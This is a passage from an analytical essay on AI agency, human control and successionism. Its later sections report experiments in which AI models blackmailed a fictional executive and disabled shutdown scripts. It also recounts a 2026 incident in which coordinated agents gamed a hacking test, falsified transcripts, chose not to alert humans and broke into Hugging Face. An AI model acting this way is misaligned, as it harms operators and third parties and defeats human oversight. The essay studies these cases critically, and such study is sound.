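Mitchell borrowed the comparison with corporations from an essay Ted Chiang wrote for BuzzFeed News in 2017. Elon Musk had imagined an AI built to pick strawberries that ended up turning the whole world into strawberry fields. Chiang replied that technology companies already behave like this when they pursue growth and ignore the damage. He thought that both the imagined AI and corporations lacked insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what they were doing was a good idea. In his view, Silicon Valley executives picture a superintelligent AI as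 a version of their own companies.

He may be right about where the fear comes from, but that doesn't make the fear mistaken. If a company can pursue growth relentlessly without feeling anything, a machine's lack of feelings is a poor reason to think it couldn't do the same.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that something is an agent if it represents how things are, has aims for how they should be, and acts on its representations to achieve its aims. A well-organised company can do all of this. List has argued elsewhere that groups probably have no consciousness of their own, so a company has roughly what this debate calls thin agency.

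List and Pettit use a puzzle about voting to answer the objection that "the company decided" is just shorthand for what its members decided. Suppose the manufacturer's three directors agree to build a new plant only if demand will rise and steel will stay cheap.

| Director | Will demand rise? | Will steel stay cheap? | Build the plant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
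| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also opposes the plant. To be consistent, the board has to overrule a majority on at least one of these questions. A board that votes on the two conditions and follows the result will build a plant that two of its three directors think it shouldn't build. List and Pettit prove more generally that no procedure meeting a few modest requirements can always derive consistent group judgements from the members' judgements on each question.

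Large firms complicate the claim that the people behind AI hold the power. In a firm with 50,000 employees, an outcome may result from a committee procedure without anyone having wanted it. Regulators can still hold the firm responsible, but the firm is a non-human agent.

Corporations also show that non-human agents can own land, patents and billions of dollars without people losing control of society. Law creates companies, and governments can tax them, break them up or dissolve them. Companies have held resources for centuries, so the idea of AI systems doing the same is not absurd, and governments' power over companies is a reason to find it less frightening.

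The reassurance has a limit because a company can't do anything without people. An employee who discovers that the firm is dumping chemicals in a river can refuse to help or call a journalist. The more of a company's work AI systems do, the fewer employees are in a position to do either. Whether an AI system could run a legal entity with no people in it is a separate question. Governments have also struggled to restrain companies staffed by people, such as the tobacco firms.

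### Owning a system without controlling it

Critics of the view that owners hold the power reply that owners may not effectively control what they own. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier 2026) gives some examples. In April 2026, an AI agent doing a routine task at a company ran into a problem and, while trying to solve it, deleted the company's database and all its backups. Another agent got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. Raghavan and Schneier argue that such agents completed their tasks, but in ways nobody had intended.

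The company had the right to decide what happened to its database but lost the database anyway. OpenAI was in a similar position in July. Hugging Face announced the break-in the week before OpenAI said its models were responsible, so OpenAI was apparently not the first to notice what its agents had done. A dictator with an army of AI systems could have the same problem. If the regime would fall without them, the dictator might be as unable to switch them off as the manufacturer's finance director is.

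Defenders can answer that owners usually lose control through their own choices. Somebody gave the agent access to the backups, and the company could have kept a copy where no agent could reach it. OpenAI could have left the filters on. This is partly why Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be liable for what their agents do, which would make precautions cheaper than accidents.

That answer is convincing for the incidents so far, in which known precautions would have made a large difference. It is less convincing as a general claim about power, because a person can be responsible for something they can no longer stop. A camper who leaves a fire burning is to blame for the forest fire, but can't put it out. If owners neglect control for long enough, or if their methods of control stop keeping up with the agents, they could be fully responsible for systems they don't effectively control.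 Having a person review each decision won't necessarily prevent this, since human review can fail.

Liability also works badly for very large accidents. A firm worth $50 million can lose no more in a $5 billion accident than in a $50 million one, so it has little extra financial reason to prevent the larger accident. In a 2021 paper comparing AI systems with group agents, List suggested allowing autonomous systems into high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or someone has agreed to take on the liability. If governments also required insurance for the full $5 billion, the insurer would have a strong reason to inspect the firm's controls before the system started running.

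## The objection that human standards and human control are the wrong starting point

Whether people fear AI systems, dismiss them or blame their owners, they usually take human beings as the reference point. Critics call this anthropocentrism, but they use the word to make two separate claims. The first, about knowledge, is that a machine's resemblance to a person is a poor guide to what it can or will do. The second, about value, is that human control is the wrong measure of how good a future is. These claims are independent, since someone could accept the first and still want humans to stay in charge forever, or welcome AI successors and still judge every machine by how human it seems.

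### Failing a test for the wrong reason

People often overrate a machine because it sounds human, but Millière and Rathkopf are more concerned that people underrate machines. They distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, whether it could do the task under ideal conditions. A nervous student can fail an exam on a subject she knows well. Researchers readily accept this about students, but when a language model fails a test, they often conclude that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake auxiliary oversight, because the researchers overlook obstacles unrelated to the ability itself.

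One example concerns sentences with nested clauses, in which a verb has to agree with a distant subject. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled these better than language models did. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

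This matters for control because companies use tests to decide what an agent can safely access. Some models do much better when they have time to write out intermediate steps. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent fails to break into the payroll system in a two-minute test, a manager may conclude that it can't, even though it might succeed if it had a week.

The danger is that a model's defenders can excuse any failure this way. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched people on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw the models do worse, and inferred that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting, which models do badly without a software tool. Researchers can check whether this reply is just an excuse by giving the models the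 tool, because if the models still fail, counting wasn't the obstacle.

Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, since those are the ones people know best. They object to turning that starting point into a requirement. If a critic defines reasoning partly by how brains carry it out, then by definition a computer can't reason, and no experiment could show that it does.

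### An inflated picture of human thought

A comparison can also misjudge the humans. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the term anthropofabulation for defining an ability in human terms while exaggerating how well humans exercise it. He first described this error in research on animals. Psychologists had compared children sitting on a familiar adult's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger through Plexiglas, and hadn't considered how much the lap might help.

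In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers ask someone to choose between options, distract them, and then hand them one they didn't choose. Most people readily explain why they picked it, often without noticing the swap. Critics who complain that nobody can see why a neural network made a decision tend to assume that people can report their own reasons, which these experiments call into question.

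Critics also say that a system which finds a way to score points without doing the task hasn't really learned the task. Buckner replies by pointing to players of the video game *Fallout 4*, some of whom spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues of a baseball player because each one earned a few experience points. People usually conclude that the designers got the rewards wrong, and nobody concludes that the players have no goals.

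Buckner doesn't claim to have shown that neural networks think as people do, and he leaves aside language and causal reasoning. His examples counter some bad reasons for denying that machines have agency, but they don't prove that machines have it. They also offer little reassurance about control, because if people with jobs and families will exploit a badly designed score for twelve hours, a company shouldn't expect more restraint from an AI agent. He also allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people. A human buyer who can't explain her choice of supplier still has a reputation to lose, so it may be sensible to ask an AI purchasing agent for better explanations than she could give.

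### Predicting a system without asking what it feels

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described agency in a way that doesn't depend on resemblance to humans. People can predict what a thing will do from its physics, or from its design, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. They can also take what he called the intentional stance, which means working out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation, and expecting it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. A chess player can't trace the currents in a computer or run its code by hand, but can safely predict that it will take an undefended queen.

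For Dennett, if this method predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system has beliefs and desires in every sense that matters. A lectern doesn't qualify because, as Dennett noted, saying that it wants to stay in the middle of the lecture hall predicts nothing we didn't already know from its being heavy and having no legs to walk on. By contrast, if the finance director expects the purchasing agent to find another steel mill when one closes, the expectation will often be right, and reading the agent's code wouldn't have produced it.

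The method's predictions are only as accurate as the wants people attribute to the agent. A manager who assumed that the agent would be embarrassed about overspending would be anthropomorphising it again, and would predict badly. Dennett himself warned in 2023 about "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human, because people find it so hard not to adopt the intentional stance towards anything that talks to them.

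The AI researcher Murray Shanahan prefers to describe such systems as unlike us. He uses "conscious exotica" for possible beings whose minds would be very strange to us. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) considers whether chatbots, which imitate human behaviour, could ever be among them. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) asks what selfhood and time could be for something without a body.

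One of his examples, from a 2023 paper with two colleagues, is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it has an object in mind from the start, but a chatbot may not have chosen one. If the user asks for the answer and then has the chatbot generate it again, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. Asking what it was thinking of all along assumes that it had chosen an object, as a person would have. Asking whether an agent "secretly intends" to take over may make the same mistake. This isn't a reason to feel reassured, because a payment goes through whether or not the agent had decided on it in advance.

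Shanahan doesn't want to ban describing AI systems in human terms. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) notes his earlier suggestion that people can use such terms fairly safely if they think of the system as playing a role.

The claim about knowledge counts against many sceptics as well as against people who regard chatbots as persons. A critic who says that an agent can't pursue anything because it has no feelings, no fear of death and no single self is treating human traits as requirements. This objection applies less to Di Paolo's argument because his model is a bacterium, which is not humanlike.

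### The case for AI successors

The claim about value has a long history in robotics. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec described future intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. He thought people should give them every advantage, as parents do, and bow out when they could no longer contribute.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), is the best-known defender of this view today. He doesn't think current chatbots are the successors. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* criticises him for denying that language models have goals, and calls that denial "a form of essentialism". In the interview itself, he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons why succession is inevitable:

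1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass to AI systems or to people whom AI has enhanced. The fourth step is the weakest, because the most intelligent people don't usually run countries or own the most land. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power applies here too. The first step also proves less than it seems to, since governments that disagreed about much else still phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

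Succession might be terrible even if it were inevitable, and Sutton gives separate reasons for welcoming it. He told Patel that if people set aside their human perspective and take the point of view of the universe, AI looks like the fourth great stage of its history, after stars, planets and life. Living things reproduce without understanding how they work, while a designed intelligence could understand itself and design the next one. Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see such beings as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. In *The future of AI*, an abstract for a talk, he also compares the politics of AI to the politics of people and recommends decentralised cooperation over central control based on fear.

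According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in Toronto in 2023 that it is arrogant to presume human goals are the best ones, and that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He thought some systems, though not self-driving cars, might be more like citizens than tools. He also pointed out that people with different goals mostly manage to live together.

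Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who shared the stage, added that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is hard to believe, given that Tasmania's government paid bounties on more than 2,000 thylacines and the last known one died in a zoo in 1936. It would be fairer to say that people have usually wiped out other species without meaning to, while hunting or clearing land. But people who worry about scarce resources expect AI systems to harm humans in much the same way.

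### Why people might refuse

People can defend their own interests without thinking themselves supreme. Villagers who resist a dam needn't believe they are worth more than the city residents who want its electricity. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar argument in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who decide that the world would be better without us, and he would ask anyone tempted to agree which side they were on. He thought the universe has no point of view from which a preference for humans would have to be justified.

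Opponents can answer that racists have also defended loyalty to their own kind. That is a serious objection to ignoring the interests of others, and if AI systems turn out to have interests, it would be a reason to treat them well. But it doesn't oblige humans to give them control, any more than opposing cruelty to strangers obliges a homeowner to give them the house.

Nobody has consented to being replaced. Sutton says that change should be voluntary, which he called a very important point, but this is hard to reconcile with his four steps. If succession will happen because no one has the authority to stop it, it will also happen to people who object. The comparison with children doesn't remove this problem, because parents who retire don't normally lose the means to live, even though their children eventually outlive them and run things differently.

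Successors might also lack whatever makes a future worth having. Bostrom imagined a technologically astonishing civilisation in which no one is conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. If Seth is right that consciousness depends on life, Sutton's great transition could produce such a civilisation. Even conscious successors could be bad. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis. He would rather treat AI as parents treat children, by giving it good values without planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether any values were universal, and Patel didn't think so, but he suggested honesty and a refusal to do harm as a reasonable start.

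Uncertainty about all this is a reason to keep human control for now, even for someone who would like AI to inherit the Earth, because people can hand over control later but may be unable to get it back once they have. In the discussion of the LessWrong essay *a case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin*, one participant asks why an AI successor couldn't take control and keep humans around to help it out of ruts. The reply is that the rut might be a fault in the AI's own values. Correcting that fault would go against what the AI wanted, so people could do it only if they were still in control. This argument is one of the best replies to Sutton because it doesn't assume that humans are better than machines.

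### Symbiosis instead of obedience

The philosopher Simon Friederich doubts that obedient AI should be the goal, but his reason is concern for humans. Researchers often call an AI system aligned if it tries to do what its operators want. Like Davidson and colleagues, Friederich worries about the power that very advanced aligned AI would give its operators. He argues that even if the first operators were benevolent, their successors might not be.

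He borrows a distinction from Bostrom between transition risks and state risks. He classes misaligned AI as mainly a transition risk, which people face while they are learning to build the technology, and aligned AI as a state risk, which lasts as long as the technology exists. As a hypothetical example, a one-off risk of 10% is greater than the total risk from a 1% chance each year for a decade, but over 50 years the yearly risk adds up to nearly 40%.

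Friederich suggests that liberal democracies aim for symbiosis with AI instead. The AI would support human welfare and respect human rights, but no individual could take it over. He compares this AI to institutions like universities, whose academic freedom protects them from powerful people who want particular findings. The AI might develop preferences of its own, such as a taste for certain kinds of art, and people would freely go along with these in return for its help.

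People staff universities and courts, and other people can reform them, so the comparison with institutions is weaker than it looks. An AI built to resist takeover would need to tell a dictator's takeover from an elected parliament's attempt to correct it. If it got this wrong, people would have deliberately given it irrevocable control. Its makers would also struggle to test it, because disobedience could indicate either good design or dangerous goals. Friederich recognises that hurrying to build such a system would be very dangerous if misalignment is the larger risk, and he has since written that development may have to slow radically.

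His proposal shows that human interests and human control are different standards. He would give up some human control in the hope that people will be safer and freer, and he would consider the arrangement a failure if they weren't.

### Machines as relatives

Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018), in *Making Kin with the Machines*, go further and reject human flourishing as the priority. They were answering a manifesto in which Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, approved of designing AI around human well-being. Drawing on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, they propose adding AI to a circle of relationships that already includes animals, plants and stones, so that people treat AI with respect and not as a tool or slave. They stress that there is no single Indigenous philosophy and that none of them speaks for a whole community.

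In the part on Cree thought, Archer Pechawis explains that the Plains Cree language divides things into animate and inanimate, and that some toys are animate only while a child is playing with them. Both kinds have a place among one's relations, so nobody has to prove that a machine is conscious before including it. When Pechawis asked the language keeper Keith Goulet about AI, Goulet immediately explained which words he would use for an AI younger sibling or older sister. Goulet said he would accept an AI as kin but treat it differently from human kin, just as he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild.

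Others were less willing. Pechawis raised the idea at a dinner party in 2018, and most of his guests, who came from several Indigenous nations, opposed it, some of them vehemently. One wrote to him later that AI had already advanced as an exploitative, capitalist technology. Pechawis thinks such doubts are well founded. He is worried about anonymous superintelligences rather than a rogue one. He fears they will work for governments and corporations and apply the values that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples.

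Suzanne Kite, who writes about Lakota thought, adds that AI is made of materials from the earth, so a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines those materials come from. On this view, the manufacturer would ask where the metal in the computers running its agent came from, as well as who can switch the agent off.

None of this supports succession. Kinship brings duties on both sides, and a relative who took everyone else's land would have broken them. But the essay doesn't explain when a community could switch off an AI relative that was harming it, and people who give up the idea of human supremacy still need an answer to that.

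### Whether humanity ever had control

"Humanity could lose control" suggests that humanity has control now. Sutton told Patel that most people have no influence over nuclear weapons and that citizens hardly control even their own states. This point is also the title of his interview with the podcaster Daniel Faggella, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*.

The objection is right that humanity has never acted as one body, and warnings about AI often obscure this. If an AI system took over an AI company's decisions, the head of the company would lose control that a farmer in Malawi never had. Anyone who predicts a loss of human control should therefore explain who would lose which powers.

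But people can lose influence that they never held jointly. No one runs the world's grain market, yet millions of buyers affect it every day. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with this scattered influence, which workers, soldiers and taxpayers have because others need them. Losing it would matter even if nobody had ever been in charge, and it could harm people who have little other power much more than those who own the machines.

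Because there is no single humanity, no one can speak for everyone in handing control to AI systems, any more than in keeping it. An AI company that decided its systems deserved to inherit the Earth would be making that choice for eight billion other people.

### Which conclusions would change

If the claim about knowledge is accepted, a lack of feelings becomes a weaker reason to dismiss AI agents, and a failed test becomes weaker evidence that they are harmless. The claim also weakens predictions based on greed or on what humans did to chimpanzees. It has little effect on the argument from instrumental convergence, which requires only thin agency, and even less on the argument about gradual disempowerment, which can hold even if the machines have no agency.

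Accepting the claim about value changes how bad it would be for AI systems to gain control, but not how likely they are to gain it. Carlsmith originally estimated a 95% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, if it happened. Someone who agreed with his other premises but thought good successors were as likely as bad ones might put this at 50%. The estimated risk of catastrophe would then fall from about 5% to just under 3%, while the chance of disempowerment would stay slightly above 5%.

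Some outcomes would remain bad under almost any view of value. If people starved because automated companies had bought the farmland, anyone who gives human suffering any weight would consider it terrible. Rejecting human supremacy is also no reason to think better of a dictator with an obedient AI army, because a human would still be in control.

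## Whether the behaviour of AI agents shows goals or role-play

Since 2025, AI agents have blackmailed a fictional executive, disabled a shutdown script and broken into a real company's computer systems. There are three common explanations for such behaviour. The agent may have been pursuing an outcome, in the sense of thin agency. It may have been trying to follow instructions that didn't say which of two demands mattered more. Or it may have been continuing a familiar story, because language models learn from text in which threatened machines often fight back.

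Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent reads an email saying that the company will switch it off at five o'clock, and at half past four it changes the administrator's password. The goal and role-play explanations predict different behaviour if the situation were slightly different.

| Explanation | Someone says that the shutdown comes first | A dull maintenance notice replaces the threat, with the same time offline | The password change fails |
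|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing an outcome | Little change, unless obeying is part of what the agent pursues | Little change | The agent tries another way to stay on |
| Unclear instruction | The interference stops | Little change | The agent may stop, if the failure makes the company's wishes clearer |
| Familiar story | Depends on whether the sentence changes the story | The interference mostly stops | The agent does whatever usually comes next in such stories |

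Goals and role-play can both explain an agent's behaviour, because a role can come with a goal. The model may then choose its actions by whether they achieve that goal, for as long as it plays the role. For example, a model that has real tools and is playing a burglar might work out how to open a safe, which an actor in the same role wouldn't need to do. Anyone managing an agent mainly needs to know what would make it stop.

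### Blackmail at an invented company

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, the model managed email for an invented company and was told to promote American industrial competitiveness. It read emails saying that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model at five that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

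The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and they had written a scenario with a plot. A reader who saw an affair and a five o'clock deadline in the same story would expect someone to use the affair as leverage before the deadline. The high rates of blackmail therefore fit well with the explanation that the models were continuing a story. They fit equally well with the explanation that the models were pursuing an outcome, since blackmail was the most direct way to prevent the replacement.

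Lynch and colleagues then varied the scenario and found that either a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals could produce harmful behaviour on its own. When they removed both, the behaviour almost disappeared, so knowledge of the executive's affair doesn't by itself explain the blackmail. But removing both also removes most of the plot, so this comparison can't show whether the models were pursuing a goal or playing out a story. Telling the models not to use personal information as leverage reduced blackmail but didn't eliminate it, so unclear instructions probably aren't the whole explanation.

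In another variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. A model knowingly playing along with a fiction should have shown the opposite pattern. The evidence is limited because the researchers didn't assign these conclusions at random, and a model may behave better when it suspects that someone is watching. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

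### Shutdown tests with maths problems

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research used a much more ordinary setting in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. A model solved a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it received a notice that the computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem. In an early round of tests, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt also asked it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100.

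Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind suspected that the remaining cases came from confusion about priorities. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its problems. When they reworded the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the interference stopped completely in Gemini, o3 and o4-mini.

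This is the clearest of the 2025 experiments because the explanations predict different effects from the one thing it changed. A system with the goal of staying on would have had just as much reason to interfere after the rewording. But the models may still have been pursuing an outcome. Much like Russell's coffee robot, they removed an obstacle to their task, until one sentence changed what counted as doing the task well.

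The result doesn't extend to every model. Palisade's later tests found that several newer ones, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered despite explicit instructions not to, and in one condition the rate reached 97%. The rate depended on how clearly the prompt stressed the instruction, as the second explanation predicts, and on how strongly it suggested self-preservation, as the story explanation predicts. Models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules that are supposed to carry more weight, and none of the three explanations predicts this.

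Attributing the behaviour to unclear instructions is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the manufacturer's staff will write thousands of requests to the purchasing agent and won't specify in advance which instruction takes priority in every possible conflict.

### Nim Chimpsky and the missing controls

In the 1970s several psychologists tried to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and some people thought she had invented a name for the swan. She might equally have been pointing out the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace at first believed his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, was forming sentences. When he studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was mostly copying or responding to his teachers' signs to get what he wanted.

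*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, finds the same weaknesses in research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as in earlier attempts to teach apes language. The research relies on anecdotes and lacks proper controls, and researchers often have no theory specific enough to establish what would count as scheming. A prompt can also supply a good part of the behaviour itself, as teachers did when they cued the chimpanzee Nim's signs.

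The criticism is strong against the TaskRabbit and self-copying stories, but weaker against the experiments above, which reported rates and varied the conditions. It still applies to how people use the 96% figure, since nobody knows how often an agent at a real company would face a similar scenario. The comparison with apes is also limited. Nim's signs got him the orange even if he didn't understand grammar, and an agent's actions can likewise have real effects even if it is only playing a role.

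Counting every run is part of the remedy. According to Business Standard's *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (2026), the AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%. This is far below the blackmail rates, as one would expect when the scenario isn't built to provoke a particular act. It would still be high for a business, since a company running 50 such jobs a day would have unsanctioned actions in about four of them. The count doesn't show why the agents overstepped.

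### How 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face

Nobody designed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an experiment on goals, so no researcher scripted it. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs events from about 1,300 transcripts of what agents wrote and did, and from a copy of the agents' messages to one another.

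The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data proving that it had got in. The instructions said that any other approach would fail. An estimated 30–40% of the targets couldn't be broken into through the specified flaw, though the test's developers hadn't intended this.

Agents in earlier runs had found a way to leave messages for one another. After this activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the affected system and wiped the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents, supposedly isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly persistent internal model". The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose hacking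 filters OpenAI had switched off for the test.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the target. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI wasn't checking their transcripts. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a grader would read the transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool that check.

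One agent directed much of this work and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace their targets with easier ones, and others tried to falsify the record of their own actions. Another group thought Hugging Face might store records of earlier tests that would show how the grader worked. On 10 July, one of them obtained working credentials for Hugging Face accounts. The next day, agents got past the company's defences and spread through its servers. About 700 were eventually involved. They took private datasets, further credentials, and material from private databases and code repositories. None of it seems to have helped them much with the grader.

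At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them, but they don't know what it was. Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of those agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked and wrote that they would wait. The attack is therefore weak evidence of whether the agents would have resisted a shutdown they saw coming, or survived one. By 13 July, other agents had gone back to OpenAI's systems and gained administrator access to one of them.

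### What the agents wrote, and who refused

Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% joined in.

Refusals were rare. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided that deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines would be unethical, but kept using the stolen access. A third asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. The agent that had obtained the Hugging Face credentials and found the first way into the company's servers vetoed the email because it might amount to manipulating a person, and the third agent complied.

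In three to six cases, an agent considered alerting a human to what was going on. None of them did it.

To find out why agents joined, the investigators had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model found that 97 were interested in the grader, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 more broadly in credentials or shared computing, while 21 mentioned helping other agents. The categories overlap, and the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully.

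There are several reasons to trust the counts of agents and messages more than the account of the agents' motives. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved, did the classifying. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although every case the team found was a small trial. A model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what produced its behaviour.

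OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation, but it agreed the scope and could remove confidential information from the published report. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. Their scope also excluded how the behaviour had developed in training, which would probably help most in telling goals from role-play.

### Goal, instruction or story?

Unclear instructions are a poor explanation for this incident, because the agents had been told which flaw to use, and many wrote that what they were doing was outside the task. A better version of the explanation comes from one researcher, who told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, so newcomers may have treated assignments on the message board as legitimate orders. That could account for how quickly they joined, but not for the agent that started the board, which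 had no orders from anyone there.

The story explanation fits the agents' tone better than it fits their responses to evidence, which showed at least thin agency. Agents wrote about "the collective", sacrifice, and "permadeath", a video game term for a character's permanent death. But some agents who guessed that memory errors were making their computers restart dropped the idea when others reported restarts without such errors. The chief organiser lost interest in Hugging Face after its helpers found no connection with the targets. Another agent set up an experiment that might have helped the others, then removed it after judging it too risky for its own task.

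It is harder to say which outcome the agents were pursuing. The best description may be that they pursued a pass for themselves and the group, and had a strong tendency to do what the other agents were doing. They clearly weren't pursuing survival for its own sake, because some ended their own runs to get information for the rest. Nor were they always pursuing their own scores, although many of those volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances and so had little to lose. Other agents joined the attack with only a vague hope of finding something useful.

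This supports a modest version of instrumental convergence. The agents had a narrow aim and acquired credentials, computing and internet access as steps towards it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classifies the behaviour as unauthorised resource acquisition. It also describes the behaviour as goal misgeneralisation, the kind of mistake the CoinRun agent made when it ran past the coin. But nothing in the investigation suggests that the agents sought unlimited resources.

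### The UN panel and its critics

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. In a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the brief distinguishes ordinary errors from misalignment. A system that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge will improve as it becomes more competent, but greater competence can make things worse if a system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions. The Panel puts the attack in the second category because the agents pursued a goal that their developers "had not assigned".

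Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* draws the opposite conclusion from the same events. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and argues that the agents broke out to serve an assigned goal more perfectly. It proposes testing whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The agent that stayed out of the attack complicates this argument. One could reply that its refusal came from training rather than from its own values, but people's values also have outside causes.

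Most of this disagreement comes from describing the goal differently. OpenAI told each agent to break into a target through a particular flaw, and the agents tried to get their work marked as a pass. The same actions achieve both when the task is possible, but when it is impossible, an agent can pass only by cheating. The Panel is right that nobody told the agents to cheat, and the essay is right that the aim behind the cheating came from OpenAI's test rather than private ambition.

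Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected liability. The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since the Panel's brief also lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. Known precautions might well have prevented the attack, as Kapoor and Narayanan think, but a company that fixed only its network isolation would still have agents that look for ways around the rules when a task is impossible.

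The Panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might occur. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio says three conditions could lead to such a loss: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He adds that misaligned goals have been observed in other cases too. According to Inc. Russia's summary, OpenAI's own report attributes the attack to an unusual combination of test conditions, a very persistent model and interaction among agents. If the combination was unusual, similar behaviour should be rare elsewhere.

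### What came out later

OpenAI has since disclosed a good deal of similar behaviour. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) reported the first cases under a new disclosure policy, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", a phrase that could come from a novel about robots. In October, Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) described cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards.

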